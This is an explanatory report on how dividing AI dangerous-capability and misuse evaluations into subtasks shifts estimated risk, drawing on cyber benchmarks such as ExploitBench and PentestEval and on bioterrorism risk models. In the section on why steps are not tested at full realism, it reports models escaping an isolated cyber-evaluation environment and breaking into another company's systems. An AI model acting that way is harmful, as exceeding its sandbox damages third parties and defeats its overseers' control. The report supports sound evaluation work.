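# How splitting AI capability and misuse evaluations into subtasks changes the estimated risk

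## What these evaluations estimate and why the task is split

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a company's network or growing a dangerous virus, or help a person do it. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, often before a release, and developers use the results to decide what safeguards a system needs and whether to release it. Evaluators seldom test the whole harmful act. Instead, they usually divide it into parts, score each part, and use the scores to draw a conclusion about the whole. Evaluators choose how to divide the act, and that choice can affect the conclusion.

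The end-to-end task is the whole dangerous task, from its ordinary starting point to the harmful outcome or a safe stand-in for it. The end-to-end success rate is the share of complete runs that reach that outcome by any route. A subtask is any part of the task that the evaluator scores separately. The decomposition is the set of subtasks the evaluator chooses, and their order.

### From a test score to a risk estimate

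A high score on a hard task does not by itself mean that an AI system is dangerous. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains why in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), using the image of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder represents the actor's resources, including money, training, equipment, access and now AI. A state laboratory starts high up and a novice starts near the ground, so the same AI system can put the gate within reach of one but not the other. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluation specifies the actor and the outcome.

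Sometimes the actor is the AI system itself. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, wrote an example protocol for systems that finish harmful tasks without being limited by human involvement. Such a test needs an agent (an AI model plus the software that lets it use tools over many steps) and a task. A misuse evaluation must also account for the skill and patience of the person misusing the system, the target's defences, and the developer's safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. Because the person might have succeeded anyway, the evaluator also needs a baseline that shows how well people do without the AI system. The improvement over that baseline is called uplift.

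Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how these parts fit into one figure. Their misuser is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The expected damage per year is then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice puts in time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to put in. The integral is just the average chance of success over patient and impatient people. The developer computes the risk with no AI system on offer and again with the safeguarded one, and the difference is the uplift in expected damage. Safeguards enter as lost time: a novice who has to spend weeks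 looking for a way round the filters gets less done in the time left.

In a hypothetical case with 20 attempts a year, $50 million of damage per success and a 1% average chance of success, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If the AI system raises the chance to 3%, the expected damage rises to $30 million a year, an uplift of $20 million. Capability tests mainly help estimate the chance of success. Estimates of the number of attempts and the damage per success come from other sources.

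Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, goes the whole way from a test to a number of deaths. The threat scenario is an attack by one to five people, acting for no state or organisation, that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The test is hypothetical and has two parts: a randomised trial in which AI help enables a further 10% of science graduates to synthesise an influenza virus, and an expert panel that judges AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory". If a system passes both, the capability claim is that it can coach an attacker in the laboratory and in planning. Righetti then runs the claim through six parameters:

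- how many people there are of each relevant type;
- what share of them could make the virus;
- what share the authorities or other defences would stop;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
- how many people an epidemic would kill.

The number of people able to engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These central figures don't multiply out exactly because Righetti simulates over ranges of inputs. The 90% interval for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to about 13%.

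The two models treat the number of attempts differently. Clymer and colleagues assume the same number with or without the AI system, while Righetti assumes that the share of science graduates who would try doubles once AI help is available. Both assumptions are plausible, and no capability test could settle which is right, because such tests don't measure how many people will want to try.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows international standards in defining risk as the combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity. A risk estimate is therefore a number or graded judgement of both. The paper called such estimates "still highly unreliable" and advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because capability is easier to measure and serves as a proxy for risk. Righetti's interval, from a year later, gives little reason to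 revise that view of the estimates' reliability. But applying a capability threshold still requires a claim about whether a model can do the end-to-end task, and evaluators usually build that claim from subtask results too.

### Why evaluators do not just run the whole task

The simplest reason to split a task is that complete successes can be too rare to count. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes each task as having a fixed probability of success for a given agent and grading method, even though the outcome varies between attempts. If that probability is p, an evaluator needs 1/p runs on average to see one success, as Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). If an agent succeeds once in a thousand runs on average, a test of 100 runs will show no successes about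 90% of the time. The evaluator could not then distinguish this agent from one that succeeds once in a million. That distinction matters a good deal when completing the task would be a catastrophe and many people might attempt it.

Splitting avoids this problem by using conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. Suppose an agent attempts a two-step task 100 times, passing the first step in 50 runs and the second in 20 of those 50. Its success rate is 0.5 on the first step and 0.4 on the second given that it passed the first, so its end-to-end success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

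The same multiplication works for longer chains, so evaluators can estimate the rate of rare successes from fewer tries. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand task consists of three steps, and the agent passes each one time in ten once it has passed the steps before. Then about ten tries at each step, thirty in all, will produce an average of one success per step. Højmark and colleagues prove that the product of the step rates is at least as stable an estimate as a direct count with the same number of samples per step. Their proof assumes that the task can be solved only by passing these steps in this order.

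Cost is another reason to split the task. METR's protocol included tasks that would take a skilled person between 64 and 256 hours, and set a compute allowance for each run of at least twice the cost of the human labour. For a thousand runs of a typical 128-hour task, the allowance would be at least the pay for 256,000 hours of work, but METR intended the whole evaluation to take a small team about a month and cost a few million dollars.

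Some steps should not be tested at full realism, whatever the budget. METR listed legal and ethical restrictions among the obstacles to realistic tasks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warns that biological evaluations can create biosecurity risks, because a test may involve working through a task that a weapon maker would have to complete. Cyber evaluations can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real crises or classified networks, and that evaluators should not try to make them do so. Evaluators therefore test the steps that are safe to test, and use a harmless substitute or an expert's judgement for the rest.

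The last reason to split a task is that a final score of zero doesn't show where the agent got stuck. In one case from *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on long security tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reusing information from earlier in a run. Checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed to obtain the information in the first place. A developer who read only the final score would have worried about the wrong weakness, and a risk analyst might have assumed a barrier that didn't exist. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for everyday assistants, keeps task completion separate from capability checks because an agent can fail a task and still pass several of the checks inside it, and completing the task doesn't prove that the agent showed every capability being checked.

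However, a system can pass nearly all the individual checks and still fail most of the tasks. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) covers 47 harmless game-programming tasks, each with many required checks. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, the average pass rate on checks of the source code ranged from 97.7% to 99.6%, while the share of tasks on which the agent met every requirement ranged from 14.9% to 55.3%. Readers who saw only the pass rates on checks would think the systems nearly perfect, and those who saw only the task results might think them unreliable at everything.

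### Three kinds of split

People who write about decomposition use the word "subtask" for quite different things, and much confusion comes from moving numbers between them.

Risk modellers split a threat scenario into stages, which are events in the world. Some stages involve no AI, such as the police finding the laboratory. Righetti's six-parameter model is one example of this kind of split. Another is the cyber model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which has parameters for the number of attackers, the chance of success for each tactic in MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attack methods), and the damage per successful attack. Where an attacker needs several techniques to achieve one tactic, the modellers multiply the chances for each. Modellers can choose how broad or narrow to make a stage. In one report, Righetti describes making a virus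 as four stages with an optional fifth, regroups these into three "hard steps" with which AI might help, and represents the laboratory work as a single percentage in the six-parameter model.

Agent evaluators more often place checkpoints within a run. One agent works on one task, and the evaluator records how far it gets. Alternatively, the evaluator starts the agent partway through, from a prepared state set up as if the agent had completed the earlier subtasks. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) stress in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that such a record, by itself, covers only single attempts from tidy starting points, whereas a real attacker may make many attempts from untidy ones.

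A third practice is to test component skills separately from the task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), an agent has to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, and it can measure each block only with a noisy instrument. The researchers first test how well the agent estimates the height of a single block. They use the result to predict how tall a tower the agent should build if it fully uses that skill, then compare the prediction with the towers it builds. This comparison is useful because an agent can have a skill and not apply it when the task calls for it.

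Only some of these numbers belong in the two-step multiplication above. The 0.4 there has to be the second-step pass rate among runs that got through the first step, starting from whatever state those runs left behind. A checkpoint inside complete runs provides that rate. A prepared state provides it only if it resembles what the agent would have left for itself. A separate skill test measures something else, even if its result is also 0.4. An expert's guess of 40% for a stage of a scenario may or may not assume that the attacker has got through the earlier stages.

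### The question of the whole

Two competent evaluators who split the same task differently should reach the same estimate, apart from sampling noise, if both splits are correct. The end-to-end success rate depends on the agent, the task and the grading method, not on how the evaluator divides the task. In practice, estimates from subtasks can be wrong. Højmark and colleagues were able to check the method because they used ten harmless tasks with success rates high enough to count. When they graded complete runs on the final answer alone, the subtask estimates were regularly too low. For seven of the ten tasks, the true rate lay outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. Risk modellers can differ even more widely. Righetti cites Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Because their models had much the same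 structure and differed in their inputs, the example does not show how much further apart two analysts might be if they also structured the problem differently.

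## Dividing the task into subtasks

Two correct splits of the same task must give the same answer because of the chain rule of probability. The chance of passing every subtask in order is

P(all) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

Each factor is a conditional success probability. Merging two neighbouring subtasks replaces their two factors with a single factor equal to their product, so the overall probability doesn't change.

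If a task has six steps, and each has a 0.8 probability of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, the end-to-end success rate is the product of the six probabilities, or 0.262. Grouping the steps into pairs gives three subtasks with a success probability of 0.64 each, and their product is also 0.262. An evaluator who runs the whole task measures the same rate directly.

The three evaluators' answers differ once their estimates contain errors, and an error shared by every step has a larger effect when the task is divided into more steps. If every estimate is 0.05 too low, the first evaluator multiplies six factors of 0.75 and gets 0.178, the second gets 0.205, and the third gets 0.212. The six-step answer is 32% below the true value, while the one-step answer is 19% below. If every estimate is 0.05 too high, the answers are 0.377, 0.329 and 0.312.

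Independent errors are less of a problem because some of them cancel. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the final figure has a standard deviation of about 19% of its value with one step, 14% with three and 15% with six. Splitting a task into many steps therefore makes the final figure unreliable mainly when the same problem affects every step, such as agent software that keeps the model from showing its full ability.

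*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) recorded how far AI agents got in attacking 41 known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It divides an attack into five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain attacks), reading or changing memory outside the sandbox, and taking over the program. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached these tiers on 41, 37, 35, 21 and 18 bugs, counting the best of three runs on each bug. The rates from each tier to the next are 37/41, 35/37, 21/35 and 18/21. By the chain rule, their product is the overall success rate, 18/41, or 0.44. Grouping the tiers differently doesn't change this product, because the intermediate counts cancel.

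One wrong subtask rate is enough to make the overall estimate wrong. Lee and Brumley's text gives the rate for escaping the sandbox as "essentially 1", but they counted only the 21 bugs on which the model had escaped. Over all 35 bugs on which it had gained control inside the sandbox, the rate is 0.6. Multiplying the 1 from the text by the other rates from the counts gives 0.73 instead of 0.44.

### Choices that move the estimate

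The baseline for the table below is the six-step task with a pass rate of 0.8 per step, and the estimate is the product of the pass rates. Each row changes one thing.

| Evaluator's choice | True rate | Estimate | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut into six steps rather than one, with every estimate 0.05 too low | 0.262 | 0.178 (against 0.212 with one step) | Magnifies a shared error, up or down |
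| Treat all six steps as necessary when the agent can do without one | 0.328 | 0.262 | Too low |
| Leave out one necessary step | 0.262 | 0.328 | Too high |
| Leave out the work of joining the steps, with a 0.95 chance of success at each of five joins | 0.203 | 0.262 | Too high |
| Count one step twice | 0.262 | 0.210 | Too low |

**Necessary and bypassable subtasks.** A subtask is necessary if the final outcome can't be reached without it. Many of the subtasks evaluators list are only the usual way to reach the outcome and can be bypassed. Suppose an agent makes a program crash in half its runs, then takes control in 40% of the runs with a crash and 20% of the runs without one. Its true success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, but an evaluator who treats the crash as necessary counts only the first term and reports 0.20. Such alternative routes also explain the low estimates that Højmark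 and colleagues measured.

Lee and Brumley write in their paper that each tier of their ladder "strictly enables the next", but in the prompt they tell the agents that a higher-tier capability doesn't require every lower one. The evidence supports the prompt's description. Bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates code while a program runs, rarely cause a crash because the compiler silently produces wrong code instead. In one of Mythos Preview's successful runs, the agent could already read and write memory inside the sandbox before it produced its first crash. Reaching the faulty code is necessary, however, since an input that never gets there can't trigger the bug. A ladder that mixes required and optional steps works well as a record of progress, but multiplying the steps' success rates together is misleading because it treats every step as required.

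Leaving out a necessary step amounts to giving it a probability of 1. Lee and Brumley give the agent a known bug and the patch that fixes it, so the agent never has to find a bug. They also leave out two later phases: turning a working demonstration into something an attacker could deploy, which includes evading detection and keeping access afterwards, and making the attack work when the attacker doesn't know exactly which version the target is running. They warn against reading their scores as a rate of real attacks. As a hypothetical example, if the omitted work before the tested steps and the omitted work after them each had a 50% chance of success, Mythos Preview's score of 0.44 would become 0.11 for the whole attack.

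In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that published risk scenarios usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. They also found that whether a step is quantified depends more on whether it can be measured than on how much it matters in the scenario.

Leaving a subtask out of a test makes the estimated success rate too high, but it can make the estimated uplift from AI too low. Suppose an attacker passes the tested steps 30% of the time with or without an AI system, but the system raises the chance of evading detection from 20% to 60%. The attacker's real success rate triples, from 6% to 18%. A test that leaves out evasion would give 30% in both cases, and so show no uplift. This is a realistic worry, because Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack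 Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that cyber evaluations often overlook evasion and persistence, areas where they thought AI had significant potential.

An agent also has to recognise what one step has produced and use it in the next, and a list of subtasks can easily miss this work. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) splits penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, into six stages: collecting information about the target, gathering possible weaknesses, filtering out those that don't apply, deciding which to attack next, writing the attack code and revising it if it fails. When the researchers score a single stage, they give the AI model the experts' answer to the stage before, but in complete runs each system has to work from its own results.

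One of their twelve scenarios shows what can go wrong between subtasks. Every system compared in it got the target to reveal source code that mentioned a hidden page for running commands. One system added the page to its list of weaknesses and used it. Another noticed the page only after more familiar weaknesses had failed. A third never noticed it. All of them had passed the earlier step, and they would have been told about the page in a separate test of the later one, so neither test would have measured whether they noticed it.

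Yang and colleagues also took a fixed pipeline running OpenAI's GPT-4o and replaced some of its intermediate results with experts' answers. The pipeline completed 31% of runs using only its own results, 50% when given the experts' list of weaknesses, 53% when also given their filtered list, and 67% when also given their choice of what to attack. The replacements corrected bad answers within stages as well as bad handovers between them, so the experiment shows how much later success depends on what earlier stages pass along, but doesn't isolate how much performance is lost in joining the stages.

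Lists of subtasks often name nearly the same achievement twice. The top tier of Lee and Brumley's ladder has two parts: redirecting the program, and running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview did both on the same 18 bugs, so the chance of the second given the first was 1. An analyst who gave each a 44% chance and multiplied them would report 19% instead of 44%. The chain rule accounts for the overlap if the second estimate is conditional on the first, but people who estimate each item separately can easily forget the condition.

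A repair step causes a similar problem. In PentestEval, revising the attack code gives the agent another chance after a failure, but multiplying by the success rate for revision treats it as another step that every attack must pass. GPT-4o's scores for the five stages that the researchers test are 0.39, 0.65, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.58. Their product is about 0.01, far below the 0.31 it achieved in complete runs. Yang and colleagues rightly don't multiply the scores. Besides the problem with revision, the first three scores measure agreement with experts, which an attack doesn't require. The score for gathering weaknesses, for instance, is the number of items that appear on both the model's list and the experts' list, divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. An attacker may need only one weakness that works, so an attack could succeed even if this score is low.

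### How published cyber evaluations cut the work

Most cyber evaluators borrow their stages from descriptions of real attacks. The Cyberattack Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. MITRE ATT&CK is a grid with attackers' goals ("tactics") along the top and the methods they use for each ("techniques") below. An attack need not use every tactic. An attacker who floods a website with traffic, for example, doesn't need to install anything on the target. When a modeller multiplies together a probability for each tactic, every tactic the attacker could have skipped lowers the product.

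Rodriguez and colleagues used both frameworks. They picked out seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service, from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and from databases of past incidents. For each type, they used incident data and experts' estimates to find bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. They acknowledged that how much a stage requires is subjective and depends on context. They then chose 50 challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. They wanted to find where AI could reduce the time, effort or expertise an attack requires, so they did not need to produce a single probability of success.

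Yang and colleagues took their six stages from a guide by the US standards agency NIST and from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, which professional testers use. Three of the stages come before any attack begins, though standard tools carry out the first and the researchers don't score it. Their scenarios generally end when the attacker can run commands on the target, so they leave out most of what the Cyberattack Chain includes in its last three stages.

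Lee and Brumley's ladder has 16 checks across its five tiers, and nearly all of them would fit inside the Cyberattack Chain's single exploitation stage. The word "exploitation" therefore covers very different amounts of work. Rodriguez and colleagues report a 6.25% success rate on exploitation for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yang and colleagues found that code written by nine models achieved its intended effect 26% of the time on average, and Mythos Preview took over the program on 44% of Lee and Brumley's bugs. The models differ in ability and were given different tasks, so these three rates can't show a trend.

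An agent may also have to go through some stages more than once. In PentestEval, the last three stages repeat for every link in an attack, and the scenarios contain between two and five links. If an agent gets past each link 70% of the time, it completes a two-link attack 49% of the time and a five-link attack 17% of the time, although both have the same six stages. The agent may also go back to gathering weaknesses when it learns something new about the target, which gives it further chances. Multiplying six success rates, one for each stage, doesn't account for either kind of repetition.

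*ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, grades each attempt as a pass or a fail instead of using the ladder, according to Lee and Brumley. For V8, an attempt passes if the agent runs a privileged helper program by any route. Lee and Brumley deliberately exclude some routes, giving credit only for code that runs in the part of V8 a remote attacker would have to reach. They recommend the *ExploitGym* method to measure how many bugs allow any code to run at all, and their own to see how close an agent comes to a realistic attack. The pass-or-fail grade is closer to an end-to-end success rate, at least for this part of an attack, but it does not show where attempts failed.

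### Who chooses the decomposition

In the Google DeepMind framework, the developer evaluated its own model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. An outside company, Pattern Labs, built the 50 challenges and kept them out of public view, and Rodriguez and colleagues ran the model with the company's agent software as well as their own. These steps put some limits on the researchers' discretion, but they still decided which attacks were representative, which stages were bottlenecks and how to group the results. The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges, or 22%. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution but 6.25% on exploitation, and it solved one of the 12 hard challenges. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The results on harder challenges support that judgment, but a reader who saw only the 40% figure might have been less sure of it.

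Evaluators can also regroup somebody else's results. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses Lee and Brumley's 16 checks and separately reports the share of runs that reach either of the top two tiers. The stated reason for this cutoff, that several public models reach the third tier from the top and then struggle, is sensible, but the choice of cutoff still changes the results considerably. In Lee and Brumley's results, which count bugs rather than runs, Mythos Preview reaches the third tier from the top on 85% of bugs, the second on 51%, and runs its own code on 44%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the three figures are 32%, 5% and 0%. A company could therefore accurately describe GPT-5.5 as succeeding on about a third of the bugs or on none of them, depending on the cutoff it chose.

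A developer that wanted a low risk estimate could divide the task into many subtasks, treat every customary step as necessary and count only the most demanding outcome as a success. Each choice would look thorough. A developer that wanted to impress customers in cyber defence could make the opposite choices to get a high estimate. None of the papers discussed here reports a developer doing either deliberately. It could also happen without bad intent, because a team that already believes its model is safe may find a long list of required steps more convincing than a short one.

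Outside researchers are more independent, though to varying degrees. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley credits to run its models, but they write that it had no part in the measurements or their interpretation. Academics designed the *ExploitGym* benchmark, while industry partners commented on the design and helped run some of the experiments.

Yang and colleagues had three experienced testers work through every scenario independently, and five experts then settled their differences, by majority vote where necessary. The three testers had initially agreed closely, scoring above 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that experts fill in the same six stages in much the same way, but it doesn't show whether they would have come up with those stages themselves, because everyone received the same instructions for each one.

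Touzet and colleagues write that governments have yet to settle who builds the risk model and who audits it. In one arrangement they sketch, developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. If the auditors could only check the developer's arithmetic, they would miss unnecessary steps in a decomposition as long as the number for each step was accurate. To catch such steps, they would need access to complete runs and permission to divide the task into subtasks again themselves.

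*Beyond End-to-End Success* fixed its checkpoints and analysis before the formal runs, so nobody could choose how to divide the task after seeing which division gave the preferred answer. This did not restrict the choices made beforehand.

### Standard stage lists

A standard list of stages would limit this freedom. If every developer reported on the same stages, with the same rules for passing them, outsiders could compare results across models and years. Rodriguez and colleagues value the Cyberattack Chain partly because it gives people a common language for discussing attacks. Evaluators who sort their challenges by stage can also see which stages have few or no tests, which a single overall score would hide.

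The main objection is that these lists describe human attackers. They record the order in which people tend to work and the steps people find hard, and an AI agent may differ on both counts. Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview completed an attack by a route that Lee and the researcher who devised the original attack had once discussed privately and rejected as too complicated to work reliably. In other cases, experienced researchers had expected the model to get much less far than it did. A decomposition written by these experts would have left out routes the model could use.

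The results for older systems in PentestEval suggest the opposite. A simple pipeline that took GPT-4o through the human stages in order succeeded in 31% of runs. Two autonomous systems built on the same model, PentestAgent and VulnBot, succeeded in 3% and 6%. PentestEval reports that in failed runs the systems often skipped from a general plan straight to trying attacks. So the human order was a good guide for a weaker model, which did worse when left to organise the work itself. But evaluators care most about the strongest models, which are the most likely to find another way. A list of stages is therefore a more reliable record of what an evaluator has tested than of what an attacker must do.

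A checkpoint that predicts one model's success may not predict its successor's. In the information-reuse task from *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 205 of the 210 runs in which it found the information, so whether it found the information almost determined whether it succeeded. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, finding the information no longer reliably predicted success, and many of the failures came later in the task. A hint that had helped the older model find the information made the newer one less likely to find it. Rodriguez and colleagues expect AI to change what each stage of an attack costs, and attackers to adapt, so they plan to keep updating their list of attack chains and bottlenecks. Each update would make the list match current attacks better, but would also make it harder to compare new models with those tested on the old list.

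## Measuring each subtask from a prepared state

Once evaluators have a list of subtasks, they need a pass rate for each. The later subtasks are hard to test because agents seldom reach them. The milestone method avoids this by starting the agent partway through the task.

### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2024. As Højmark and colleagues and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe it, the evaluator works in four steps:

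1. Divide the task into milestones, which are subtasks that the agent must pass in a fixed order.
2. Set up a prepared state before each milestone, with the files and message history the agent would have if it had passed the earlier ones.
3. Run the agent several times from each prepared state and count the passes. Phuong's team ran it ten times.
4. Multiply the pass rates, as in the chain rule.

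Suppose the task is to set up a Bitcoin wallet, with three milestones: installing the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. If the agent passes these in 8, 5 and 4 of 10 runs respectively, its estimated chance of completing the whole task is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. Phuong's team used a Bayesian version of this product, which differs most from the simple product when the agent passes few or no runs.

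As with any list of subtasks, the estimate is too low if the agent can complete the task in a way the list doesn't cover. The estimate can also be too high or too low if the prepared states differ from those the agent would have reached by itself.

### Why the estimate is steadier

Take the earlier example of a task with three steps, each of which the agent passes one time in ten. A direct count over N complete runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the success rate. Dividing by p² gives the variance relative to the size of the thing being estimated:

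direct count: (1/p − 1)/N

product of milestones: about [(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + (1/p₃ − 1)]/N

The bracket is 1,000 − 1 = 999 for the direct count and 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 for the product, because the difficulty of the steps multiplies in the first and adds in the second. With 100 samples per step, the standard deviation of the product is about 54% of the true value, compared with 316% for a direct count of 100 runs. The two tests need about the same resources if the steps are equally long.

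The second formula, which Højmark and colleagues use in their proof, omits some smaller terms, but the product still has the lower variance when they are included, as they are in the 54%. A more serious limitation is that the proof treats the estimates for different milestones as independent. If the starting states for the second milestone come from only a handful of the agent's own passes at the first, a few unusual passes can distort the estimates for every later milestone.

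### The older methods it resembles

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces the idea of splitting a rare event into likelier ones to work in the 1950s by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission and by Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth on the shapes of polymers. In multilevel splitting, the researcher chooses a series of levels on the way to the rare event. Whenever a simulated path reaches a level, the computer copies it and continues each copy from that point.

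Suppose 20 of 100 paths reach the first level, the computer makes five copies of each, and 10 of those 100 copies reach the end. The estimate is 20/100 × 10/100 = 0.02. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) notes that this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability.

Subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate how often a structure or a power grid will fail, follows the same logic. It requires a number that measures how close a case is to failure, and a series of thresholds on that number. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) describes a version that sets the thresholds so that each intermediate step has the same fixed probability, below one half. To get more cases beyond a threshold, the computer makes random changes to cases already past it and keeps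 the changed cases that are still past it, which is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling.

These methods have two protections that the milestone method can lack. First, the levels can't be bypassed. If a beam fails when it bends by ten centimetres, every failed beam has also bent by five. An agent's progress through a cyberattack has no such measure, so the evaluator has to guess which steps every successful run will include. Second, the simulation continues from cases that have actually occurred. An evaluator keeps this protection by starting the agent from its own successful runs instead of from a human-written solution to the earlier steps.

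Human-written starting states do have practical advantages. They are the same for every model, and they let an evaluator test the fifth milestone when no agent has yet passed the fourth. For the most dangerous tasks, there may be no successful runs to take starting states from.

The choice of starting state can change the estimate considerably. Suppose an agent passes the first step in half its runs, leaving tidy work in 30% of all runs and messy work in 20%. It then passes the second step 80% of the time from tidy work and 30% of the time from messy work, so its true success rate across both steps is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.30. An evaluator who starts every second-step run from tidy, human-written work will estimate 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the human's work is so unfamiliar that the agent passes the second step only 40% of the time, the estimate will be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

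### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues checked the milestone method on ten tasks that involved using a terminal, running Python code, and solving logic and mathematics problems. They describe the tasks as coming mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, but their task list marks only four of the ten as adapted from it. They picked highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method.

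They ran each task 100 times from start to finish, then took 100 samples at each milestone. For milestones after the first, each sample started from a randomly chosen run in which the agent had passed the previous milestone. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o on six tasks and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on four, with a limit of 30 messages.

The researchers graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the right value at every milestone, in order, and the right final answer. Outcome grading counted only the final answer. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column shows results for a different method, expert best-of-N, discussed below.

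| Task and model | Milestones | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Strict grading | Outcome grading | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script (GPT-3.5) | 2 | 0.1 (0.3) | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Debugging program (GPT-3.5) | 2 | 36.4 (45.2) | 30 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Marathon pace (GPT-3.5) | 2 | 17.6 (23.2) | 20 | 25 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence (GPT-4o) | 3 | 66.6 (75.3) | 72 | 76 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa (GPT-4o) | 3 | 31.7 (39.8) | 38 | 48 | 1.7 |
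| Scavenger hunt (GPT-4o) | 5 | 39.2 (47.7) | 46 | 79 | 0.4 |
| Food sales (GPT-4o) | 2 | 76.9 (84.4) | 73 | 95 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci square (GPT-4o) | 3 | 24.8 (32.8) | 27 | 29 | 1.7 |
| Freon volume (GPT-4o) | 2 | 55.6 (64.9) | 58 | 91 | 0.2 |
| Double then double (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 95.2 (96.6) | 96 | 96 | 0.4 |

The method did well under strict grading, where only one task, the agent script, had a measured rate outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. Under outcome grading, the seven tasks mentioned earlier had rates outside their intervals, and all seven estimates were too low.

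The mean milestone estimate was 44%, the mean strict rate 46% and the mean outcome rate 58%. Sampling accounts for about two points of the 14-point gap between the milestone estimate and the outcome rate. The other twelve points come from runs in which the agent got the right answer without passing every milestone in order. In the freon task, these were more than a third of the successful runs.

This happened in several ways. In one problem the milestone was a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Another milestone had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess. An agent could also do the work correctly and forget to submit the intermediate result. The grader then missed its progress, which also lowers the estimate, though the agent hadn't really taken another route. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem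 to get worse on complex tasks. A programmer debugging a large codebase, for instance, can often fix the faults in different orders.

The agent script most resembles a dangerous-capability test, because success was rare. The agent gave the right final answer in 3 of 100 runs, thirty times the estimated rate of 0.1%. Three successes is not much data, but the lower end of a 95% interval around that count, about 0.6%, is still above the estimate's upper limit of 0.3%.

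It is also the task where the starting state made the most difference. Only seven of the 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven produced poor work. When the researchers reran the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The strict rate was 1%, but one success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. That range includes both estimates, so the test can't show which starting state gave the better one, but changing only the starting state moved the estimate more than fortyfold.

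GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these errors may be different for current agents, but the reason for the low estimates doesn't depend on the model. The complete runs used the same prompt as the milestone runs, including the instructions to submit intermediate results. The comparison therefore can't show whether those instructions helped the agent by telling it what to work out next.

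### Expert best-of-N

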